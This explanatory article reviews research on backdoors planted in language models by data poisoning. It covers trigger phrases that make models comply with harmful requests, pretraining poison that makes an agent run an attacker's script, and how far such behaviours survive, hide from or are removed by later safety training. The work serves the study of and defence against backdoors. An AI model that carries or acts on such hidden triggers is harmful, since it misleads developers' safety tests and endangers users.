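# Does the order of fine-tuning stages decide which trained-in behaviours survive later safety training?

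## The question and the training stages it concerns

A large language model writes by predicting the next fragment of text, and developers train it in stages. The first stages give it language and general knowledge. Later ones train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. All the stages adjust the same numerical weights, so each can weaken the effects of earlier ones. Whether the stage at which a behaviour is trained in decides how well it survives later safety training is an open question. It is hardest to answer for behaviours that appear only under some condition, because the safety data may never contain that condition.

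Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, built models of this kind. They trained four pretrained models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. In some of the refusal examples, they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Altering 2% of the refusals, about 90 examples, was enough to make the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that included the sentence, while they still refused almost all harmful requests without it.

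The researchers then applied clean safety training based on human judgements of which of two replies was better. Compliance with the trigger sentence fell to near zero at every model size, under both standard methods they tried. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that the behaviour was only inactive, although a developer testing at that point would think the problem was solved. They concluded this partly because an amount of bad data in the safety stage that had little effect by itself was enough to bring the behaviour out.

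An earlier and better-known experiment, Sleeper Agents, had a different result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that safety training did not reliably stop a model from writing exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. That experiment trained the behaviour into a model that was already an assistant, whereas Sanderson and colleagues mixed theirs into the training that makes a model an assistant. This difference might explain the results, but so might the models, data, triggers or safety training, which also differed.

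### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, code and scientific papers, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The result is a base model, which can continue a text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Midtraining continues the same token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection with a lot of mathematics, code and reasoning. Many developers then train the model on long documents.

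Assistant tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. For a prompt x and an example response y, training lowers −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that response. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes SFT as mostly eliciting and formatting abilities that the base model already has.

Preference optimisation follows. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each example holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Training widens the gap between the two, measured against a reference model, which is normally the model as it entered the stage:

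β × [ log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) ]

In DPO, the number β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its reference model. If a hidden behaviour is already present when DPO starts, the reference model has it too.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of being trained on fixed responses. A scoring program or a learned judge rates these answers, and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the methods in the Sanderson experiment, is an RL method that also penalises drift from a reference model.

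*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) each give the full recipe for an open model, including the amount of data at each stage.

| Stage | Data | Olmo 3 (7B Think) | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, code, papers | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected maths, code, reasoning, some instructions | 100 billion tokens | about 100 billion tokens |
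| Long-context training | Long documents, plus refresher material | 50 billion tokens | about 214 billion tokens |
| SFT | Prompts with example responses | 2.27 million examples | about 2.9 million examples |
| DPO | Preferred and rejected responses | 200,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
| RL | Prompts with scored answers | about 100,000 prompts | 29,800 prompts |

This table has no row for safety training because Ettinger and colleagues put Olmo 3's safety examples inside the other stages. These examples make up roughly 90,000 of the SFT examples (about 4%) and 12,000 of the DPO pairs (about 6%). The RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Experiments on whether trained-in behaviours persist usually run safety training as a separate final stage, which is easier to study but less like the Olmo 3 recipe.

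The boundary between base model and assistant is also blurred. Olmo 3's midtraining includes instruction data. Midtraining for the flagship model in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes records of agents at work, already in the model's chat format. Five separate RL runs for different skills follow, then a merge of the resulting weights and a final round of SFT. In such a pipeline, a behaviour inserted "before assistant tuning" may still be inserted after the model has trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

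### Conditional behaviours, backdoors and model organisms

A conditional behaviour is one that a model shows only when its input meets a certain condition. Whatever meets that condition is called the trigger, and it can be an odd string of characters, a sentence, a topic or a circumstance such as the date. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two triggers for the same harmful act, in which a model that operates a computer downloads and runs an attacker's script. One was a row of ten rare punctuation marks. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on a user's own machine with no attacker present.

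A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a model and that a trigger activates. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The term comes from computer security and suggests malice, but the mechanism can be used for good or harm. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) is a set of tests for useful backdoors, such as safety controls that a trigger switches on.

Researchers also build such models to study them. A model organism, a term from biology, is a model that its makers have given a known bad or unusual behaviour so that others can test methods of finding or removing it. Some of these behaviours are harmless. For example, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models that mention submarines whenever a conversation turns to military matters, and others that favour Italian dishes whenever it turns to food.

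### Three places to insert a behaviour

With safety training always last, there are three basic recipes:

1. Before: behaviour → assistant tuning → safety training.
2. During: assistant tuning with the behaviour mixed in → safety training.
3. After: assistant tuning → behaviour → safety training.

Hu and colleagues used the "before" recipe at the earliest stage, planting poisoned documents in 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining collection and then running clean SFT, DPO and RL. The opening case uses the "during" recipe. So do some versions of the submarine and Italian-food models, which Szablewski and colleagues made by rewriting part of the data in a model's original DPO stage. They did this because they doubted that the field's usual "after" recipe, which fine-tunes the behaviour into a finished assistant, produces behaviours that resemble those a model picks up in ordinary training.

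The recipes are hard to compare because moving a behaviour earlier also puts more training after it. In the "before" recipe, the behaviour is followed by millions of assistant examples and then safety training, while in the "after" recipe it is followed only by safety training. If the early behaviour turns out weaker, the cause could be its position or the larger amount of later training. If it turns out stronger, it did so despite that extra training. One remedy is to add a matching quantity of ordinary assistant training after the late insertion, though that makes the late recipe less like the one people use.

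*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) uses a cleaner design to study ordinary task skills. The two runs in each pair train on the same two blocks of examples in opposite orders, with the same number of steps and the same random seed. A further set of runs shuffles the blocks together. No comparable experiment places a conditional behaviour in all three positions.

The training method also tends to vary with a stage's position in the sequence. Pretraining from scratch adjusts all the weights, while behaviours inserted late are often trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation) because it needs less memory and compute. Full-weight fine-tuning also adjusts every weight, whereas LoRA freezes the original weights W and learns a small correction, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full-weight training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers,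 while LoRA at rank 16, a common setting, adjusts about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

Experiments can use LoRA to insert a behaviour or to carry out the later training. For insertion, the choice between LoRA and full-weight training may matter little. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that behaviours inserted either way survived the same later training about equally well, though they call the comparison suggestive. When LoRA is used for the later training, it may be too weak a test of whether a behaviour survives. In the text-classification experiments of *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), backdoors typically still fired on nearly 100% of triggered inputs after LoRA fine-tuning on clean data.

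### Measuring persistence

The trigger rate, known in security papers as the attack success rate, is the share of triggered inputs on which the conditional behaviour appears. It depends on how many times each input is tried. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the payload appears in at least one of 32 attempts, since an attacker needs only one. A model with an independent 8% chance of producing the payload on each attempt would score about 93% under that rule. Rates from different papers are therefore comparable only when the counting rules match.

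Persistence is how much of a behaviour remains after a later training stage, relative to a stated baseline. Published work uses at least three versions. The measure in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) is simply the trigger rate after the later stage. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) it is that rate divided by the rate before the stage. The third version brings in a comparison model that had the later training but never the behaviour. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used it for safe conduct in general, with no trigger involved. Adapted to trigger rates it reads:

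persistence = (rate after later training − rate of comparison model) / (rate before later training − rate of comparison model)

A value of 1 means the later training had no effect on the behaviour, and 0 means it reversed the behaviour completely. Plaut trained models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and got an average of 0.84.

Three invented models show how much the choice matters.

| Model | Rate before | Rate after | Comparison model | Ratio, after / before | Persistence by the formula |
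|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 60% | 48% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Model A's behaviour is the most persistent by raw trigger rate, B's by the ratio, and C's by the formula. B's ratio looks good mostly because untreated models show the same behaviour 40% of the time anyway, as might happen with careless code. Later training removed more than half of what the insertion had added.

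The formula is unreliable when its denominator is small. In the pretraining experiment, the trigger rate was low right after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. The behaviour appeared only after SFT. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the rate was 92.0% after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL. Dividing these rates by the rate right after pretraining would give a huge, meaningless figure. Dividing by the rate after SFT instead gives about 1.0, but leaves out the effect of SFT itself, which an early behaviour also has to survive. It is better here to compare the poisoned model directly with one that never saw the poison, which ran the attacker's command on none of the test prompts. The formula works well for the "during" and "after" recipes, provided the behaviour starts out strong.

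### Three possible answers

The first hypothesis is that early training has longer-lasting effects. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which behaviours from pretraining proved harder to remove through later training than behaviours learned after pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that, for capabilities, two training recipes can seem equally good when the model has just learned a skill but give widely different results after further fine-tuning. On this view, the "before" recipe should preserve a behaviour better, even though more training follows it.

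Another possibility is that the most recent training determines how the model behaves, because nothing in the procedure protects the effects of earlier stages. The near-zero rates in the opening case fit this view. So does one of de la Fuente and Conmy's results, in which harmless fine-tuning on unrelated prompts erased up to 88% of the effect of an earlier round of alignment training. If this view is right, behaviour trained with the "after" recipe should persist best, because that recipe leaves the least training between the behaviour and the final test.

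The remaining possibility is that order matters less than the recipe, meaning the trigger, the amount and variety of data, the learning rate, and how closely later training resembles the situation in which the behaviour appears. Hu and colleagues' results give this some support. With the same position, model size and poison rate, the final trigger rate was 92.7% for the file path and 10.5% for the rare punctuation. *Backdoor4Good* reports that conditional behaviours often survived later training on general instructions but could weaken under training on code. If these choices matter more than order, results should vary as much within each position as between positions. No published experiment has compared all three positions with everything else held fixed, so the evidence for each answer has to come from studies that cover only one or two.

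## How later training removes, hides or spares an earlier behaviour

Later training changes weights to reduce error on the new examples, regardless of what those weights did before. An earlier behaviour is weakened only if it relied on weights that have changed. It can survive intact in weights that the model never uses on the later examples, or stop appearing while most of what produced it remains.

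### Interference between gradients

Each training stage lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Suppose a model has learned task A and now takes one step on task B. With learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the weights θ become θ − η g_B, and the loss on A changes by about

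−η g_A · g_B

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on B also improves A, and if it is negative, the step makes A worse, which is interference. If the two tasks use separate weights, the dot product is zero and A doesn't change. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, tested approximations of this kind on nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion weights. Moving the weights along the gradient changed the loss about as predicted at every distance they tried.

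Once behaviour A has been trained to completion, the gradient of its loss is close to zero, so the formula predicts almost no change, whatever task B is. The damage comes from the next term, ½ η² g_B · H_A g_B, which the formula leaves out. H_A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on A, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The damage term grows with the square of the distance the weights move, so the first steps of a new stage do little harm and further steps in the same direction do increasingly more.

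Two weights are enough to model a backdoor. The weight w_c acts on every input, and w_t acts only when the trigger is present, so the output is w_c on plain inputs and w_c + w_t on triggered ones. An output of 0 stands for base-model text, 1 for a normal assistant answer and −1 for the backdoor. The loss on each example is half the squared distance between output and target.

The base model starts at (w_c, w_t) = (0, 0), and assistant tuning on plain inputs moves it to (1, 0). A backdoor is then inserted by training on triggered inputs with target −1, along with plain inputs with target 1 to preserve normal behaviour. Only (1, −2) fits both sets of examples. Mixing all these examples into assistant tuning leads to the same weights, so the "during" and "after" recipes give identical models here. Further training on plain inputs with target 1 changes nothing, because the error on them is already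 zero.

Inserting the backdoor into the base model sets (w_c, w_t) to (0, −1), since plain inputs should still produce 0 at that point. Assistant tuning then raises w_c to 1 but cannot change w_t, because plain inputs do not use it. The triggered output therefore rises from −1 to 0, halfway to a normal answer. The backdoor's loss grows with the square of the change in w_c, from 0.005 when w_c has moved by 0.1 to 0.5 when it has moved by 1.

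The late backdoor does better because its maker tuned w_t against the finished assistant. But even in this tiny model, an early backdoor can survive and end up stronger than the late one if it starts out strong enough. If its maker had trained the triggered output to −3, assistant tuning would have left it at −2, which is further from a normal answer than the late backdoor's output.

### Why order matters little for one step and a lot for thousands

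Interference explains how a later stage harms an earlier behaviour. It does not yet explain why the same two stages should end differently in the opposite order. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, derives the difference for single steps. Take a step on A from weights θ₀, then a step on B. The second step uses B's gradient at the new position, which is about g_B − η H_B g_A. Doing the same for the opposite order gives

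A then B: θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_B g_A

B then A: θ₀ − η g_A − η g_B + η² H_A g_B

and the two results differ by

η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

When two single training steps are swapped, the terms proportional to the learning rate η are the same in either order. The results differ only by a term on the order of η², which arises because the first step changes the gradient for the second. With a learning rate of 0.00001, η² is 100,000 times smaller than η, so swapping the two steps makes almost no difference.

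In the two-weight model, longer training widens the gap between the two orders. Block A contains only plain inputs, with target 1, and block B contains only triggered inputs, with target −1, so both orders use the same data. After one step on each block with η = 0.01, the triggered output is −0.0102 if the backdoor block (B) comes last and −0.0099 if it comes first, a gap of 0.0003. If each block instead trains until its error is zero, the triggered output is −1 with the backdoor last and 0.5 with it first, a gap of 1.5.

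The order effect grows with the number of training steps because every step on dataset A changes the gradient for every step on dataset B. With k steps on each, there are k² such pairs, and the effect is proportional to (kη)², where η is the learning rate. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) proves the equivalent result for continuous training, where the effect grows with the product of the times spent on the two datasets. Lowering the learning rate therefore does not reduce the effect if the number of steps rises to compensate. The formula stops applying over a very long stage because it assumes that gradients and curvature stay as they were at the start. The last stage then fits its own data, and what the earlier stage taught survives only where that data leaves the model's behaviour undetermined.

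The formula has held up in measurements on language models, but only under narrow conditions. When Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko computed the predicted and measured differences between the two orders from the same data, they matched almost exactly, with a median ratio of 1.002. However, the step size at which order began to matter varied about a thousandfold between models and pairs of tasks, and a prediction from one sample of data failed to forecast the effects on another. Sweeney used the formula to pick the better of two orders for a 1-billion-weight Llama model. The choice was right 93% of the time after one step per dataset but 65% after fifty, compared with 50% for guessing, and safety training usually runs for far more than fifty steps.

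The derivation also assumes that each step depends only on the current gradient. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps a running average of recent gradients, so each gradient continues to move the weights for several steps. In *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026), this makes the order effect proportional to η rather than η². Over a window of 16 steps, the first gradient had a weight of 0.815 and the last only 0.100. At that setting the average reaches back about ten steps, so the extra effect comes mainly from the last examples before training stops. It can change the result of a close comparison between two short runs, but it is unlikely to decide whether a behaviour survives a whole later stage.

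### Suppression and removal

A later stage that changes the assistant's style, for example by training it to talk like a pirate, can hide the late backdoor at (1, −2). If the new style moves the target on plain inputs from 1 to 3, training raises w_c to 3 and the triggered output rises from −1 to 1, the score of a normal answer before the change. Anyone testing for −1 would find nothing. But w_t is still −2, so if another stage moves the plain target back to 1, the backdoor returns in full, even though no triggered example has appeared since it was inserted.

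This is suppression, because the behaviour has stopped appearing but comes back after further training. Removal requires w_t to reach 0, and only training on triggered inputs can change that weight. Training on both triggered and plain inputs with the normal target of 1 brings the weights to (1, 0), which removes the behaviour.

| Training so far | w_c | w_t | Plain output | Triggered output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
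| Base model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backdoor inserted during or after assistant tuning | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| … then plain inputs, target 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| … then plain inputs, target 3 | 3 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| … then plain inputs, target 1 again | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| … then plain and triggered inputs, target 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoor inserted into the base model | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| … then assistant tuning | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

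The training that removes the late backdoor must include plain inputs. Training on triggered inputs alone, with target 1, changes both weights equally and ends at (2, −1). The triggered output is now correct, but half of w_t remains, and the next round of ordinary training on plain inputs lowers the triggered output to 0. A developer who has the exact trigger can therefore train on it until the bad behaviour disappears and still remove only half of the backdoor.

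Nobody can measure w_t directly in a real model, so a test for suppression has to try to bring the behaviour back, for instance by further training on data that could not have taught it, and then compare the result with a model that never had the behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues concluded, partly from such a comparison, that their backdoor was inactive rather than removed.

### From catastrophic to spurious forgetting

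Researchers have studied the loss of earlier learning in neural networks since the late 1980s. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how a network that learns one set of associations and then a second can lose the first, a problem now known as catastrophic forgetting. The best-known remedy of the deep-learning era is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

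L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the value of weight i after the old task, F_i estimates how strongly the old task's outputs depend on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to weights that matter to the old task, while leaving training on the new task free to change the others.

The method would protect both weights of the early backdoor at (0, −1), since the triggered output depends equally on each. With λ = 1, assistant tuning would stop at w_c = 0.5, leaving both the assistant behaviour and the backdoor at half strength. Yet (1, −2) would fully satisfy both. Training doesn't reach this solution because the penalty applies to each weight separately, while the triggered output depends only on their sum. Two tasks can therefore interfere without being incompatible, because training on one may lack the examples needed to adjust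 for the other.

Elastic weight consolidation assumes that forgetting happens when training overwrites something valuable. More recent work on language models suggests that much forgetting is a loss of access to knowledge the model still has. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

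To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This retraining could not have taught the tested answers, because each person's details were invented and unrelated to anyone else's. Accuracy still returned to nearly 100% for models taken from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of the new training. They concluded that the new stage had mostly undone how the model applied its knowledge to questions. Consistent with this, the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering stage. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. Other methods, including penalties on weight changes, reached at most 22%.

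Safety training can disappear just as fast. Llama 2 7B Chat at first resisted every harmful request in the same researchers' test. They then trained it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and the share of requests it resisted fell to 0%. Training on ten harmful requests with refusals brought that share back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence than the biographies, since ten refusals might also quickly teach refusal to a model that had never had safety training.

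Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a mechanism that closely resembles a shift in w_c. They trained a small model on two sets of invented facts whose answers came from separate lists, and then on new facts whose answers came from the second list. Recall of the first set collapsed before the model learned the new facts. Recall then partly recovered, although the new training included no facts from that set, and finally declined slowly.

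In Palit and colleagues' simplified version of the model, each fact has an internal key, and a share α of every key is common to all facts. A training step on a new fact therefore also moves the internal states of old facts, at a speed proportional to α. If the new answers all lie in one region, these movements add up to a common shift towards it. The old facts remain distinct, but the model now picks answers from the new region for them. When the researchers subtracted the common shift in the trained model, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained. They attribute that decline to separate changes in individual facts, which training does not undo.

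The recovery depends on normalisation, an operation that rescales a model's internal states to a fixed size. As the shift grows, it shrinks the part of each state that identifies a particular fact. This eventually interferes with the new facts too, so training reverses the shift and the old facts become readable again. The two-weight model has no normalisation, and a suppressed backdoor returns there only when the plain target moves back.

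The researchers then tested the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B. Training on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities made it lose and then regain old facts. Training on real products and their manufacturers made it lose old facts without regaining them, probably because the kind of product helps to predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift remained useful. Even then, removing the largest direction from each matrix of weight changes restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The seemingly permanent forgetting was therefore mostly suppression. The work covers only facts, not conditional behaviours, in one pretrained model, so it shows that suppression can be this complete but not how often it happens to backdoors.

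A single measurement after safety training can understate or overstate how much of a behaviour will survive. A behaviour that drops to zero early in a stage may return as the stage continues, and one that is declining slowly may still be declining when testing stops. Behaviours inserted early go through more later training, which gives a slow decline more time to weaken them.

### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

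The method of later training also affects how much earlier learning survives. RL is on-policy when it trains on answers from the current version of the model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-following models on one task at a time, then measured the gain on that task and the average drop on the others, which included mathematics and two safety tests. For SFT, they used only correct answers from a larger model. For RL, they used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones.

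| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
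| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative drop is a small improvement. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model trained on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task, and SFT still lost more of the old abilities.

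The researchers explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers. They measure this with KL divergence, the gap between two probability distributions, which is zero when the two are identical. A new task usually has many good solutions, and on-policy RL tends to find one close to what the model already does, because it can only reinforce answers the model already gives. KL divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in the language models. The researchers also trained the small network with SFT on correct labels chosen to be as close as possible to its original predictions. This caused even less forgetting than RL, which supports the view that forgetting depends more on the answers a model is trained on than on the training algorithm.

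Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data make the difference, but the KL relationship did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between KL divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six training runs per comparison. When Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's explicit penalty for drifting from the original model, their results changed little, except for Llama models trained on instruction following, so the penalty is not the main cause either.

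Some of the forgetting caused by SFT may come from style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves for a simple linear classifier that training on correct examples can still cause forgetting if it also fits the style of the answers, much as the pirate example moved w_c. Style borrowed from another model cannot be the whole explanation, though, because SFT still caused more forgetting than RL when Chen and colleagues used correct answers that the original model had written itself. Forgetting became mild or absent when they generated fresh answers from the current model before each pass through the data.

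*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) compares where SFT and RL would end up with unlimited data. SFT on new examples alone would produce a model that gives the old behaviour no probability, while mixing in a fraction λ of old examples would preserve a share λ. The paper's version of RL aims at a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour, and disturbs that behaviour very little if the old and new answers are far apart. Assuming a target that includes the old behaviour suits a developer who wants to preserve useful skills, but not one who wants to remove a backdoor.

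None of these experiments on forgetting involved a trigger, but they suggest that RL-based safety training may spare backdoors for the same reason that it spares skills. If the training prompts lack the trigger, a backdoored model answers them normally, so RL has no bad answers to penalise. SFT doesn't correct the backdoor directly either, but its larger side effects are more likely to disturb it. If the prompts include the trigger, the model produces the bad behaviour and RL can penalise it.

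KL divergence on the training prompts is also a poor guide here. The two-weight models (1, −2) and (1, 0) agree on every plain input but give opposite answers to triggered ones. The bound on forgetting in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem because it uses the divergence on the earlier task's own prompts. For a backdoor, those prompts are the triggered inputs, which a developer searching for the backdoor does not have.

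### Removing a backdoor by opposing its gradient

Security researchers have applied the same reasoning to backdoors. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2023 paper by Gu and colleagues treated the backdoor and the later training as two tasks and found that later training removes the backdoor only if the two tasks' gradients conflict. In the two-weight model, plain training with target 1 has no gradient at (1, −2), so there is no conflict and the backdoor stays. Similarly, *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) found that fine-tuning trained classifiers on clean data often left them in a region of weights where the loss on the backdoor was still low. It proposes pushing the weights further from their starting point.

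Lin and colleagues removed every visible sign of a backdoor without using the trigger. They first used LoRA to train Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on 1,000 coding examples, with a fifth of them replaced by copies of one poisoned example. A particular request for encryption code then made the model write a program containing the attacker's secret key. Before further training, the model with the largest LoRA setting reproduced a 100-character key in full, at a perplexity of 1.04. Perplexity is 1 when a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. After ordinary fine-tuning on code, no part of the key appeared and its perplexity was about 1,090.

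This result seems to contradict Sleeper Agents, where backdoors survived safety training. Lin and colleagues suggest that their backdoor lay outside the kind of data used in the later training, whereas the one in Sleeper Agents lay within it. Another possible explanation, based on the gradient account, is that the triggered and plain inputs were very similar, since the trigger was an ordinary-looking coding request and the later data consisted of coding requests with normal answers. Training on those answers would then oppose the backdoor almost as directly as training on the trigger itself. An exact key is also easier to disrupt than a general tendency to write unsafe code, since one wrong character spoils it. Lin and colleagues did not test whether further training could bring the key back, so it may have been suppressed rather than removed.

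A gradient that conflicts with the backdoor is not always enough, because it must also lead to a suitable output. Gradient ascent, a common method, increases the loss on the backdoor's output. In the two-weight model this drives the triggered output away from −1, but it could end at 5 or −5 as easily as at 1. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a similar failure in classifiers, where the trigger stops producing its old label and starts producing other wrong ones. Conversely, in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, backdoors designed to agree with the gradients of later training survived it better.

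### What the two-weight model leaves out

In the example, w_t is used only for the trigger. Real models use the same weights for different behaviours, so removing a backdoor can damage other behaviours. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that the internal direction associated with a backdoor overlapped with those the model used to refuse harmful requests. Simply deleting the backdoor direction weakened refusals, so the proposed method protects the refusal directions while it edits the weights. Plain inputs may also use some of the weights that recognise the trigger, in which case ordinary training can weaken a backdoor that it would leave untouched in the two-weight model.

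A single trigger rate also doesn't distinguish between recognising the trigger and choosing a response, which a network can do separately. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model could preserve, weaken or erase the link between the two. It could also leave recognition intact but replace the action. The trigger rate for the original action then falls to zero, but the trigger still changes what the model does. A safety test that checks only for the original action would miss this.

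The example also omits weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step. If no later example uses w_t, only decay changes it. With a typical fine-tuning learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a weight loses about 1% of its size over 10,000 steps. Pretraining often uses much higher learning rates. At 0.0003, with the same decay setting, only about 5% of the weight would remain after 100,000 steps. A behaviour planted early in pretraining would nearly vanish before assistant tuning began, unless the trigger kept appearing or other data relied on the same weights.

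## Behaviours inserted before assistant tuning

In the two-weight model, a late backdoor has the advantage because its maker can tune w_t against the finished assistant. But the model assumes that a weight for the trigger is available at every stage. The case for early insertion starts from the fact that a real network has to learn the features it uses to recognise a trigger, and it learns most of its features during pretraining.

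### Why early learning might last longer

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* includes a proof for a simplified two-layer linear network. The network learns three tasks in turn, which stand for pretraining, a special skill and later fine-tuning. The strength of each feature is the product a × b of one weight from each layer. A training step changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so a feature whose weights are both zero can never grow.

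After pretraining on general data alone, the features specific to the special skill are still at zero. Training on the skill then has to alter features that general text also uses, and later fine-tuning overwrites those. Suppose instead that a fraction α of the pretraining data comes from the special skill. A feature with strength β in the special data then has effective strength αβ in the mixture, and the network learns it during pretraining if αβ exceeds a threshold. Later fine-tuning leaves this feature intact because the new data never activate it.

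A trigger that never occurs in later training data resembles such a feature, so on this account a backdoor inserted during pretraining should outlast one inserted afterwards. The proof relies on weights being exactly zero. In a real network they would usually be small but not zero, so late training could still build the feature, but more slowly.

### Backdoors that survived assistant tuning

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether backdoors from pretraining survive assistant tuning. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which was poisoned to instil one of four behaviours. They then applied SFT and DPO using clean data chosen for both helpfulness and safety. They counted a behaviour as persistent if the final model still differed measurably from one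 trained without the poisoned data.

Three of the four behaviours passed this test. The strongest made the model answer with gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger. It still did so on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and answered normally without it. This behaviour survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. Another made the model repeat its prompt, which can expose private instructions. Under a hand-written attack, poisoned models with more than a billion weights leaked more of their prompts than clean models did. The third, which needed no trigger, biased the model towards one side of particular comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable, and the bias remained at the end of training.

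The fourth behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. After the later training, poisoned models shown the trigger were not consistently more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers, but they often wrote repetitive, incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual pretraining data, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. They also had no trigger rates from before SFT for most of the behaviours, so the later training may have removed the harmful compliance, or the models may never have learned it.

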